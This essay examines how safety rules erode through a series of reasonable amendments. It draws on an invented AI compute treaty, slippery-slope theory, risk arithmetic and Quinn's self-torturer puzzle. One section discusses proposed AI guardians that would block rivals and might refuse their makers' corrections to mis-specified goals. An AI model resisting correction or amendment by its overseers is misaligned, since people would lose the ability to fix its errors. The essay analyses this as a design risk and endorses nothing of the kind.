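# Incremental loosening of safety rules through individually reasonable amendments

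## Why safety rules are amended, and how small amendments can undo them

Incremental loosening of safety rules occurs when a series of amendments, each reasonable when adopted, together remove the protection that a rule originally gave. Regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and aircraft know the problem well, since their rules change all the time and mostly for good reasons. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where developers revise their own safety policies and some writers want a machine to enforce a few rules.

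In an invented example, a group of countries signs a treaty to prevent dangerous AI training runs, the computations that produce AI systems. The treaty caps every run at 100 units of computing. Engineers estimate that a run of about 2,000 units would produce a system able to help an amateur make a pandemic virus, so the drafters have left a wide safety margin. Inspectors visit each large data centre once a month. Over the next nine years, the member countries adopt six amendments.

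| Year | Amendment | Reason for it | Largest legal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (original treaty) | | 100 |
| 1 | Three public laboratories may run at five times the cap, in sealed buildings | Researchers cannot learn to control systems that nobody may build | 500 |
| 3 | The cap rises from 100 to 200 | Tests of systems at the cap found no danger, and the cap is slowing drug research | 1,000 |
| 4 | Inspectors come once a year | Hundreds of visits turned up no breach, and inspectors are scarce | 1,000 |
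| 6 | Adapting a finished system no longer counts towards the cap, if it takes no more computing than the original run | Hospitals that adapt systems to their own records keep breaking the rule by accident | 2,000 |
| 7 | Any company with a qualified safety team may use the laboratories' exemption | Three laboratories cannot do all the work | 2,000 |
| 9 | Holders of the exemption may send systems to partners outside the sealed buildings | Other scientists need to repeat the experiments | 2,000 |

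The final text only doubles the cap, to 200. But a company with a safety team may now legally train a system with 1,000 units, use another 1,000 to adapt it, finish in the months between two inspections, and send the result to its partners. The treaty was meant to prevent this run. The exemption, the higher cap and the new definition together multiply the limit by 20 (5 × 2 × 2), to 2,000 units, a figure no delegate ever voted on. Any one of these changes alone would have allowed a run of at most 500 units.

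An *amendment* is a formal change to a rule, to its thresholds or definitions, or to how inspectors judge compliance. It is a *loosening* if it permits more risk than before and a *tightening* if it permits less. The year 4 amendment is a loosening even though it leaves the legal limit unchanged, because a breach can now go undetected for most of a year. The *baseline* is the version of the rules, or the level of risk, against which reviewers compare a proposal. In year 6 the delegates compared 2,000 with 1,000 and saw a doubling, but they would have seen a twentyfold increase if they had compared it with the original treaty. A baseline that resets to the current rules after every amendment is a *moving baseline*, and most of the problems in the invented treaty come from it.

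The last basic term is the *safety margin*, the distance between the conditions that the rules let a system reach and the conditions at which it fails. The treaty began with a factor of twenty and ended with none. Physical margins wear away in much the same way. McGarity and Steinzor (2012), in *The End Game of Deregulation*, describe a pond near Kingston, Tennessee, where the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, dumped wet coal ash for half a century and raised the walls as the pond filled. The original design called for earth walls, but the company later built them partly out of ash. An engineer who testified for neighbouring landowners concluded that the dike, whose foundation did not match the design, grew weaker as it grew higher. In December 2008 it burst, and 1.1 billion gallons of sludge flowed into the river and across 300 acres of land. Poor management and a weak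 layer deep under the pond also contributed to the failure. Still, the state's advisory panel listed as a critical deficiency the company's apparent failure to understand or consider "the evolutionary process of the construction". Although each raising of the wall was approved, it seems that nobody was responsible for assessing the whole wall.

### Slippery slope, salami tactics and drift

The text of the six amendments does not reveal how they came about. At least three different histories would fit.

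One way small amendments can undo a safety rule is through a slippery slope. *Slippery Slope June*, a blog series in The Volokh Conspiracy that reprints a 2003 *Harvard Law Review* article, defines this as any case in which decision A, which a person may like or at least tolerate, materially raises the probability that *others* will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. A and B need not be degrees of the same thing. The standing example in the series is gun registration leading to gun confiscation, and one of the likelier routes is that the government would know from the register which houses to search. In the invented treaty, the first exemption might work in a similar way. It creates a privileged group, companies outside the group ask why they are excluded, and the year 7 amendment extends the exemption made in year 1. Whether A raises the chance of B is a factual question,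 and A could instead lower it. Registration, for example, might rouse gun owners to fight further controls harder.

In other cases, someone plans the gradual change, or at least keeps wanting more. The name "salami tactics" goes back to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have got his rivals to give up ever larger pieces of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without starting a major war, describes them as repeated small *faits accomplis* (changes made without the other side's consent) that win ground from a rival, each too small to provoke serious retaliation. They work when reversing each change would hurt the losing side more than accepting it, so that accepting is the sensible response every time. Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book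 on military threats, credited children with inventing the tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The military idea has to be adjusted before it applies to rules, because an amendment normally needs the consent of the people it disadvantages. In regulation, salami tactics means deliberately taking in small slices what others would resist if asked for it all at once. For example, a company that wants 2,000 units might back an exemption for three public laboratories without mentioning what it will ask for later. The company does not need a complete plan, because *Salami Tactics* also includes opportunists who keep taking what early success has opened up. The paper points out that a state with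 such ambitions has good reason to present each move as limited. A promise that an amendment is the last one therefore sounds the same whether or not it is sincere.

The remaining possibility is that nobody intends the outcome and no step causes the next. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, took his title phrase from the economist Alfred Kahn, whose example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Most people in Ithaca would have preferred to keep the trains, but they lost them through thousands of separate choices to go by car, bus or aeroplane. Odum's own example is the coast of Connecticut and Massachusetts, where almost half of the marshland disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Landowners and officials converted it in hundreds of small tracts, and nobody ever decided whether the two states should keep their marshes, though Odum thought the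 public would probably have said yes.

Drift of this kind is harder to see in a system with several layers of protection. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, a study of industrial accidents, Rasmussen (1997) argued that organisations under commercial pressure migrate towards the boundary of safe operation as people try to do their normal work cheaply. When several defences guard against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect, so one department's safety can come to depend on defences that another has already given up. He traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium to choices about ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetables, made by people who could not see what the others were doing.

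The distinction matters mainly because each pattern calls for a different response. Against salami tactics, it helps to ask who gains from the whole series and to resist early, while the slices are still easy to refuse. Against a slippery slope, it helps to ask how A will change the next vote by giving someone money, equipment or a legal precedent that they lack today. Drift has no opponent to resist and no first step worth blocking, so the only defence is for someone to keep track of the total change. Real sequences mix all three. The hospitals in year 6 wanted only relief from a clumsy definition, but a company with larger ambitions could still have welcomed the change.

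### The AI guardian

Suppose the countries in the example grew tired of inspections and gave enforcement to an *AI guardian*, an AI system that permanently enforces a small set of rules against catastrophic risks. No such system exists, but several writers have proposed something similar.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to build far more powerful AI safely. He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that progress lets smaller groups do greater damage with less money and skill, and that human agencies will become less able to watch for it. He also claims that a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a superintelligence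 that reliably does good. Because he judges a permanent or very long-lasting restraint on new technology undesirable, his Nanny must cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he admits is arbitrary. In a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a version that would hold back superhuman AI forever.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes a narrower proposal. It considers a race between powers such as the United States and China, in which countries that fall behind might start a war rather than let a rival win. The night watchman, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and would prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might overpower it. It would leave ordinary crime to states.

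A guardian would fix one weakness in the invented treaty, the shortage of inspectors, but not the others. The machine would enforce the rules as they stand, so in year 9 it would allow the run of 2,000 units.

Most of the proposals stop short of barring everyone from amending a guardian's rules. Goertzel considered the objection that the makers might specify the goals badly and then find that the system would not let them correct the mistake. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and could offer only a built-in instruction to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals. He conceded that the system might misread that instruction too. Rules may also need to change as knowledge improves. The figure of 2,000 units, for example, is an estimate that better evidence could raise or lower. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses guarantees that the United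 States might give about its AI systems, notes that researchers often regard the ability to modify an AI's goals as a precondition for reducing accidents. It adds that a technique for making an AI's behaviour permanent would work just as well for poorly chosen or malicious principles as for good ones.

Safety rules are also amended because people change their minds, as they are entitled to. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), advanced AI could make agreements binding for so long that they persist even if both parties come to regret them. The night-watchman proposal therefore includes a procedure for amending the system's duties or retiring it. The procedure is deliberately difficult because the major powers would have to agree. The text should not name today's powers, since they may not matter in a hundred years. The system would block every other attempt to change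 its aims. That seems sensible, but it means that everyone who wants to loosen the rules, for good reasons or bad, would have to go through the same procedure for as long as the system lasts.

### Why the stakes differ

Ordinary safety rules that have loosened tend to be tightened again after a disaster. McGarity and Steinzor note that American nuclear regulators imposed much stricter requirements after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, that new airline safety rules have followed nearly every major passenger crash, and that Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency new powers over chemical plants after the disaster at Bhopal in 1984. But they think this correction has been failing. Four years after the Kingston spill, the federal government had still not acted on coal ash, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 produced no new legislation.

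If a rule fails against the kind of disaster a guardian would exist to prevent, there may be no chance to correct it. An engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control might leave nobody in a position to revise the rule. Some smaller failures would no doubt serve as warnings, but they might not come first.

This also weakens the evidence people use to justify loosening rules. The year 4 amendment relied on a clean record, which we would expect whether the rule was unnecessary or working. If a strict rule holds the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand each year and a loosened version lets it rise to one in a hundred, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% under the strict rule and about 90% under the loose one. Ten years of experience would barely help us distinguish the two rules, even though the annual risk is ten times higher under the loose one.

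### The case for loosening

Most loosening is harmless, and much of it is an improvement because the rule was too strict, caught the wrong people, or no longer fit the technology. The Volokh Conspiracy's series takes slippery slope worries seriously but argues that they cannot always settle the matter. People accept police departments, although creating one may lead to arming it, and in some countries has eventually led to a police state. Refusing every first step for fear of the last would mean refusing all change. Even reasonable fear can do harm, because a good measure can fail when people who support it vote against it for fear of what might follow. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls this a "slippery slope inefficiency".

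If nobody can loosen a rule, any mistakes in it also remain, and people may stop obeying it. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following their rules exactly. He thought that working close to a visible boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin, because excessive margins tend to erode unpredictably under pressure. If so, forbidding amendments would sometimes lead people to loosen rules in practice without recording the change.

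The invented treaty could have met all six requests. If the drafters had fixed the laboratories' exemption at 500 units instead of five times the cap, and kept counting adaptation for anyone who used the exemption, the hospitals would still have got their relief and the drug companies their higher cap. The largest legal run in year 9 would have been 500 units, a quarter of the danger level. Drafting it that way would only have required someone to read each new amendment alongside the earlier ones.

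## How small risks add up, and when reasonable steps can have an unreasonable sum

The effects of the amendments to the invented treaty were easy to add up because the important ones all changed the same number, the size of the largest legal run. Most loosenings instead slightly raise the chance of a disaster, and it is harder to see how those increases add up.

A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If the rate is 0.001, a society has a 0.999 chance of getting through one year, 0.999 × 0.999 of getting through two, and so on. For small rates this product is very close to an exponential, which gives the formula

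P(at least one catastrophe in T years) = 1 − exp(−H),

where H, the total hazard, is the sum of the yearly rates over the T years. If the rate stays at h throughout, H is simply h × T. While H is small the probability is almost equal to H, so small risks add like ordinary numbers. As H grows the probability levels off below 1.

Suppose a treaty body starts with a yearly risk of practically zero and adopts ten loosening amendments a year, spread evenly over the year. Each permanently adds 0.0001 (one in ten thousand) to the yearly hazard rate. Over 50 years, one such amendment alone adds 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 to the total hazard, or about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Many people would accept that in exchange for a useful new drug. But after 50 years, 500 amendments are in force and the yearly risk is about 5%. The hazard rate has risen steadily from 0 to 0.05, averaging 0.025, so the total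 hazard is 0.025 × 50 = 1.25. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 1 − exp(−1.25), or about 71%.

| Years | Amendments in force | Yearly risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 20 | 200 | 2% | 18% |
| 30 | 300 | 3% | 36% |
| 40 | 400 | 4% | 55% |
| 50 | 500 | 5% | 71% |

The total hazard grows with the square of time, because the amendments and the years of exposure both accumulate. A society on this path has a 95% chance of getting through the first decade without an accident, so that decade is a misleading guide to later risk.

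Judging an amendment by how much it raises the 50-year chance of catastrophe is also misleading. With no existing risk, our amendment raises that chance by 0.5 percentage points. With an existing total hazard of 1.25, it raises the chance by only 0.14 points, from 71.35% to 71.49%. A committee using this measure would consider the same loosening less harmful as the danger grew. The yearly hazard rate avoids this problem because the amendment adds 0.0001 to it whenever it is adopted.

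### Safeguards that back each other up

So far each amendment has added the same amount of risk regardless of the others. This is no longer true when several safeguards protect against the same accident. Suppose three safeguards fail independently, each one time in ten when needed. All three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If a system has three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Removing any one of them leaves two, which fail together one time in a hundred, so each removal, judged alone, adds 0.009 to the probability of total failure. Removing two leaves a single safeguard and adds 0.099, more than five times the 0.018 obtained by adding the separate increases. Real safeguards may do worse, since a single flood or power cut can disable several at once.

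Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, notes that hazards can reinforce or offset each other, so their joint effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Yet regulators tend to look at one hazard and one decision at a time, partly because the law gives each agency a narrow mission and partly because considering everything is expensive. The departments that Rasmussen described made the same error when each relied on defences that another had already given up.

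### The telescoping argument

This arithmetic doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. People accept risks to gain benefits, and each of the 500 amendments brings a benefit. The strongest objection to worrying about the sum is that if every step really was an improvement, the whole series must be one too.

Let V(k) be the value of the rules after k amendments, with all their benefits and risks counted. Then

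V(n) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n−1)].

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and only the first and last remain. If every bracket is positive, the total is positive.

This is a good argument, and it applies to the worked example. If each amendment's benefits outweigh an extra 0.0001 of yearly risk, then the society is right to accept all 500, along with the 71% chance. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has reason to check whether the individual benefits were really so large. If the catastrophe would kill four billion people, an extra 0.0001 of yearly risk means an expected loss of 400,000 lives a year, and very few amendments are worth that.

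The same argument applies to the safeguards. A reviewer who considers the second removal after the first has taken effect will find that it adds 0.09, which together with the 0.009 from the first gives the correct total of 0.099. So a moving baseline does no harm if reviewers value each step correctly. The treaty delegates erred in year 6 by treating a doubling of the largest legal run like any other, although this one used up the last of the safety margin.

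The conclusion that the final rules are better than the original ones is also fairly modest, because an even better set may have existed, as one did for the invented treaty.

However, anyone who thinks a series of amendments went wrong has to show where the argument fails. The argument works only if every step is judged by the same measure, that measure covers everyone affected, and each step is estimated correctly against the rules then in force. If the sum is bad, at least one of these conditions must have failed.

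### Risks rounded to zero

The simplest failure is to treat a small risk as zero. Many review systems have a *screening threshold*, a size of risk increase below which a change gets little or no review. Nuclear regulators, for example, publish numerical thresholds. If the treaty body had set its threshold at 0.0002 a year and kept no running total, all 500 amendments would have passed, and its records would have shown no added risk.

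*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) lists ignoring tiny chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Parfit allows that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But suppose a component in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days, and the hazard formula gives a 63% chance of a catastrophe by then. Parfit concludes that no chance is too small to count when the stakes are very high or when people will take the chance very many times. Both conditions usually hold for the risks that permanent rules against catastrophe cover.

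He then turns to effects too small to notice. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he cannot detect once he has had some water. Clearly they should all pour. In another case, the Harmless Torturers, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, although no torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off.

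Parfit gives two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. The first is that a pain can get worse by less than the victim can notice, so each torturer inflicts a large total of suffering spread thinly over many people. The second is that each torturer belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. Parfit believes the first but prefers to rely on the second, because many people think a lone torturer who added a single imperceptible increase in pain would do nothing wrong. He advises people to ask whether their own act will harm others, and also whether it is one of a set of acts that together will harm others.

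Safety amendments often raise risk by too little to notice. If an amendment raises the yearly risk from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the change won't be detectable in accident records, and its supporters can say with some justice that nobody will notice. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) gives a reason not to conclude that the amendment makes no difference. Suppose a machine has levels from 0 to 1,000, where level 0 is painless, level 1,000 is horrible and neighbouring levels feel alike. Two lotteries each have a thousand equally likely tickets. The tickets in the first give the victim levels 0 to 999, and those in the second give levels 1 to 1,000, so every ticket is one level higher. If no single step up made the victim worse off, swapping the first lottery for the second would not either. But the lotteries share levels 1 to 999, so the swap only replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance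 of no pain with a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible pain. That is obviously worse, so at least one step up must make the victim worse off.

Elga proves only that two claims cannot both be true. The first is that no step is worse than the one before. The second is that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed to leave its only possible victim no worse off. Most people will want to keep the second and so reject the first. The argument does not use a numerical scale of value, so it is harder to reject than the telescoping-sum argument. It does not show which step does the harm.

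### Outdated baselines and other people's risks

Parallel reviews undermine the requirement to judge each step against the rules then in force. Suppose two agencies each review the removal of a different safeguard in the same month, and both use a rule book that still lists all three safeguards. Each correctly reports that its proposal increases the risk by 0.009, but when both approvals take effect, the risk increases by 0.099. Reviewing the proposals in sequence would fix this if the later reviewer knows what the earlier one approved.

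Other series go wrong because the people who decide bear only part of the risk. Suppose a treaty has ten members, and each wants an exemption that would benefit it by 5 units but harm every member, itself included, by 1 unit through added risk. Each country gains 4 from its own exemption. If the countries trade votes until all ten exemptions pass, each gains 5 and loses 10, for a net loss of 5. The telescoping sum doesn't apply here because it requires every step to be judged by the same measure, and each country judged its exemption by its own gain.

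The total harm is easier to miss when each person's share is trivial. In Parfit's example, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, which seems too little to matter. But the delays add up to about 33 minutes, probably much more than the driver saved. When most commuters reason this way, they all sit in traffic. The problem is worse when the people who bear the risk have no vote, as with people not yet born, because they cannot demand anything in return.

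### Noisy estimates and one-way proposals

Even with the right measure and the right baseline, reviewers can misjudge an amendment because estimates of risk and benefit contain errors. These errors would partly cancel if they were random and proposals to loosen and tighten rules were equally common. But most amendments to a safety rule come from people it restricts.

Suppose a proposed loosening of a safety rule would do slightly more harm than good, and reviewers recognise this seven times out of ten. If a company submits it every year and each review is independent, the chance that it passes within five years is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. One mistaken approval is enough, because few people then have a strong reason to propose reversing it.

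Something similar happens even if nobody resubmits a proposal. Among many proposals whose true value is near zero, the ones that pass tend to be those whose benefits the reviewers overestimated. So approved amendments are, on average, worse than the reviewers estimated, even if the reviewers are unbiased. Reviewers could compensate by requiring benefits to exceed the risk by more than their usual error, and by treating a proposal's fifth submission with more suspicion than its first.

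In ordinary regulation, experience eventually exposes some of these mistakes, and Wiener recommends that regulators revise rules as they learn. For risks that could end civilisation, he instead favours precautions, because such disasters are too rare and destructive to learn from in this way.

### A measure that shifts

The telescoping sum also fails if the measure of improvement changes between steps. Suppose an amendment improves research by 2 points and worsens the inspectorate's budget by 3. It passes in a year when everybody is worried about research. The next year everybody is worried about money, and an amendment passes that improves the budget by 2 points and worsens research by 3. Each amendment counted as an improvement by the standard of its year, but together they leave both research and the budget 1 point worse off.

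The treaty delegates had a different good reason for each change, but there is no sign that anyone compared those reasons by a common measure. Experiments in which people judge a long series of cases suggest that standards can also shift while the question stays the same.

One can try to prevent this by fixing the measure in advance, but a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn seems to show that some ordinary preferences have no such measure.

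### The self-torturer

In Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), a person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the wearer may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but may never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so every week the wearer has what Quinn calls "a clear and repeatable reason" to turn the dial up. At 1,000 the wearer has $10 million but is in agony, and would gladly give all the money back to return to 0.

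The wearer prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. No measure V can represent these preferences, because V would have to rise at every step and still end up lower than it began. Quinn still thought the preferences were reasonable. If he was right, the telescoping argument does not cover such cases, because it assumes that a suitable V exists. His advice was to choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. As *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains, standard theories of rational choice do not support that advice, because the wearer would still prefer the setting one higher than the chosen one.

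Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that the self-torturer wrongly treats small differences between neighbouring settings as no difference at all. Suppose the wearer first tries the settings many times in random order and describes each one. The wearer might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Since the top of the dial is clearly worse than the bottom, some neighbouring settings must differ in this way. On their view, a sensible wearer should treat the difference as evidence of slightly more pain, and at some point the money will no longer make up for the extra pain.

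Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think this is ingenious but incomplete. The wearer may care only about how the pain feels now, and a difference in average descriptions is not a difference in that feeling. They also offer a version with no hidden differences, in which each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer and gives the same pleasure. Every choice is then identical, so standard theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. Yet someone who smokes a few and then quits does not seem irrational. The 500 amendments similarly add equal risks, but the benefits of real amendments are rarely equal. The first exemption usually goes to the people who need it most, which gives a standard theorist a reason to accept some amendments and refuse the rest.

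Tenenbaum and Raffman base their own solution on *vague projects*, such as writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish the book, and on most afternoons reading the newspaper would be more pleasant, but someone who always chose the newspaper would never write it. Tenenbaum and Raffman infer that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Staying reasonably free of pain is also a vague project, so the self-torturer may refuse an offer that would be well worth taking on its own. If this is right, a regulator may reject a harmless-looking amendment purely because it belongs to a series, without showing that the amendment itself does damage.

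They add a variant, the Amnesiac Self-Torturer, who forgets every earlier turn of the dial, blames his pain on an accidental injury and has no reason to expect further offers. It seems perfectly rational for him to accept each offer, yet he ends in agony. A review body that looks at each amendment alone is in the same position.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends standard theory by treating the puzzle as a case of the *sorites*, the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. So at some point one grain must make a difference, even if that point is vague or unknowable. In Elson's precise model of the self-torturer, each turn of the dial brings money worth 5 units of value, while the harm from the pain grows by about a third. The best place to stop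 is setting 10, and from about setting 16 onward the wearer is worse off than if they had never started. Real preferences are vague, so there is a range of settings where it is reasonable to stop. Elson admits that he has not solved the version in which neighbouring settings feel exactly alike.

In *Quinn's Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou sides with Quinn. She finds the replies to his critics compelling and thinks the case does challenge the usual assumptions about rationality. On her account, people not only rank options against each other but also judge each one on its own, as fine or terrible, and a rational person does not let a series of favourable comparisons lead from a fine outcome to a terrible one. She and others have applied the puzzle to environmental damage. The problem can arise without any conflict between people, so even a committee with a single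 shared set of preferences could amend its rules step by step until the result was disastrous.

The vagueness also explains why limits are hard to defend. The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) notes that the reasons for choosing a particular limit are often too vague to forbid a small increase. The treaty's cap of 100 units has the same weakness, because there is no good argument that 100 is safe and 101 is not. Quinn's advice to fix a stopping point and keep to it answers this problem. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a version of that advice, arguing that someone who abandons a plan to stop at one point has little reason to expect to keep to any later one. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person who planned to stop at setting 25 can stop at 26 instead. That seems right for an ideally rational person, but a committee whose members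 change and whose applicants come back every year has much less reason to trust itself to stop at 26.

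## How one amendment makes the next easier

Unlike the self-torturer, who decides alone, committees change rules by voting, and one amendment can alter the next vote even if every member's judgement stays the same. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), lists the ways this can happen. It defines a slippery slope broadly, as any decision A that makes it more likely that others will bring about B, which includes effects that work through logic, habit, money and swing votes.

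Volokh argues that the risk of A leading to B depends on where other voters, legislators and judges will draw the line. He is answering critics, who often dismiss this risk on the ground that anyone can tell A from B. Those who would allow B once A is in place need not be a majority, as long as they have the deciding votes.

### A compromise that some voters like least

Suppose an assembly of 99 delegates has banned a dangerous kind of experiment. Some delegates want to exempt a few licensed laboratories, and others want to repeal the ban. The assembly divides into three groups of 33.

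| Group | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ban | Repeal | Exemption |
| Moderate | Exemption | Ban | Repeal |
| Permissive | Repeal | Exemption | Ban |

The exemption beats the ban by 66 to 33, with the moderate and permissive delegates voting for it. Later, repeal beats the exemption by 66 to 33, because the strict delegates prefer repeal to the exemption and vote with the permissive ones. No delegate has changed their mind, yet if someone had proposed repeal at the start, the strict and moderate delegates would have defeated it by 66 to 33.

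The strict delegates' ranking makes sense if a partial ban is expensive to police. Under a total ban, every such experiment is a breach, so inspectors only have to find one. Once some laboratories have licences, inspectors must also check who holds one and whether each experiment stays within its terms, and cheats can pass their work off as licensed. Suppose the strict delegates think the ban prevents 10 units of harm and costs 2 to police, for a net benefit of 8. The exemption prevents only 4 and costs 6, a net loss of 2. Repeal prevents nothing and costs nothing, so they put the ban first, repeal second and the exemption last. Volokh calls the result an administration cost slippery slope. He thinks the US Supreme Court came within one vote of giving up its rule that obscenity has no free-speech protection, partly because its test for obscenity was so hard to apply.

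Two-thirds of the delegates still prefer the ban to repeal, so they could vote to restore it and return the assembly to where it started. Lister (2006) points out in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* that a slope of this kind needs some "stickiness", such as a rule that change takes more than a bare majority. If our assembly requires two-thirds, both loosenings pass with exactly the 66 votes needed, but restoring the ban fails if even one of its supporters hesitates. Several probably will, since by then companies have built laboratories and the inspectors have found other jobs.

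Volokh says that slippery slopes are unlikely if voters are well informed and rational and have *single-peaked* preferences, which means that people at either end prefer the compromise to the opposite extreme. Suppose 30% of voters want no change, 40% want a moderate change and 30% want a radical one. The moderates can join the radicals to pass the moderate change, then join those who wanted no change to block the radical one. If the strict delegates in our assembly had preferred the exemption to repeal, the exemption would have survived by 66 to 33. Anyone who warns of a slope like this one should therefore be able to identify who ranks the compromise last and explain why.

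One amendment can make the next easier by removing an objection about cost. In Volokh's example, 20% of the public oppose police cameras on street lamps, 20% want cameras but no face recognition, and 60% want both. In each of the last two groups, three in ten vote no for now because of the expense. Cameras alone get 56% (14% plus 42%), while cameras with face recognition would get only 42%. Once the government has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears and face recognition gets 60%. The invented treaty's exemption for public laboratories could work in the same way. In year 1, some delegates who were willing to admit companies might have objected to the cost of sealed buildings, guards and trained inspectors. By year 7 all of these existed. Volokh suggests asking of any proposal what information, tools, experience and legal powers it would create, and which later decisions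 those would make cheaper.

Others dislike the compromise because they think it unfair. Volokh imagines a state that funds only public schools and is considering paying for private ones. Half the voters would support paying for all private schools, but the change needs 55%. Paying for only secular private schools gets 60%. After that, 60% vote to include religious schools, because a fifth of the public would have preferred no private funding but cannot accept excluding religious schools. The same sense of unfairness may have helped the companies in year 7 of the treaty. A delegate could think that nobody should have had the exemption and still find it indefensible to reserve it for three laboratories.

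A court may prefer no rule to a rule with an exception, even if no legislator does. If a city bans picketing outside homes but exempts labour disputes, American courts will probably strike down the whole ban, since they consider a ban that depends on the content of the protest worse than either a general ban or none.

Finally, some people hate to see others flout a law. In Volokh's marijuana example, voters who would rather keep the drug legal may still vote for harsh enforcement once a weak ban exists, because they think an ignored law breeds contempt for all laws. Here the dislike of flouting leads to strictness, but it can also weaken a safety rule, because repealing or redefining a law also stops people from flouting it. In year 6, hospitals kept breaking the treaty's rule by accident, and the delegates changed the definition instead of the hospitals' behaviour.

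### Refusing a good first step

Moderate delegates who foresee this have a reason to vote against the exemption, although it is their favourite option. If the exemption will lead to repeal, they are choosing between the ban and repeal, and they prefer the ban. They join the strict delegates and defeat the exemption by 66 to 33. The assembly keeps the ban even though two-thirds of its members would prefer a lasting exemption.

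This is the slippery slope inefficiency, and promises do little to prevent it. The permissive delegates prefer the exemption to the ban, so they would gain by promising never to propose repeal. But once the exemption is in force, they do better by breaking that promise, and the moderates know it. The strict delegates could make the exemption safe by promising to defend it, but they don't want to, because their willingness to vote for repeal later keeps the ban in place now.

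Making B harder when adopting A can help. Constitutional limits do this, and so can the design of A. Volokh suggests that a legislature worried about face recognition could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with it. Likewise, the treaty's drafters could have licensed three named buildings with fixed power supplies, so that admitting companies would have required building from scratch.

Volokh also recommends packages in which each side wins something and loses something. In our assembly, the moderates might agree to the exemption only if the same vote also funded better inspection equipment. If that cut the cost of policing the exemption from 6 units to 3, the strict delegates would prefer the exemption to repeal, and the exemption would no longer lead to repeal.

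### Vague words and precedent

Everyone in the assembly understood the difference between an exemption and a repeal, but in other cases amendments blur that difference by replacing clear words with vague ones. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote the leading article on this in 1985. *The Role of Slippery Slope Arguments* explains that he contrasted the "instant case", the tolerable solution on the table, with the "danger case", the intolerable result that might follow. According to Lister, Schauer traced the risk to imprecise language. An amendment can replace a rule that is clearly distinct from the danger case with one that is hard to distinguish from it.

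The treaty's year 7 amendment fits this description. A meter can show whether a company has followed "no run above the cap", but "any company with a qualified safety team" depends on what counts as qualified, which applicants will interpret differently.

A line that is merely arbitrary is less of a worry. A jury of six is not noticeably better than a jury of five, but if a court sets the minimum at six, the line is clear. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the field, takes a similar example from a 1999 article by the legal scholar Eric Lode: a speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30. Lister concludes that such lines are stable as long as everyone agrees that there has to be one. If so, the treaty's cap of 100 units was more stable than it looked. People who wanted a higher cap would still press for one, but the cap would not rise merely because nobody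 could prove that 101 was dangerous. Lister thinks slides are caused by words like "hateful", whose meaning more careful measurement would not settle because people disagree about it morally. "Qualified" and "safe" seem to be partly words of this kind.

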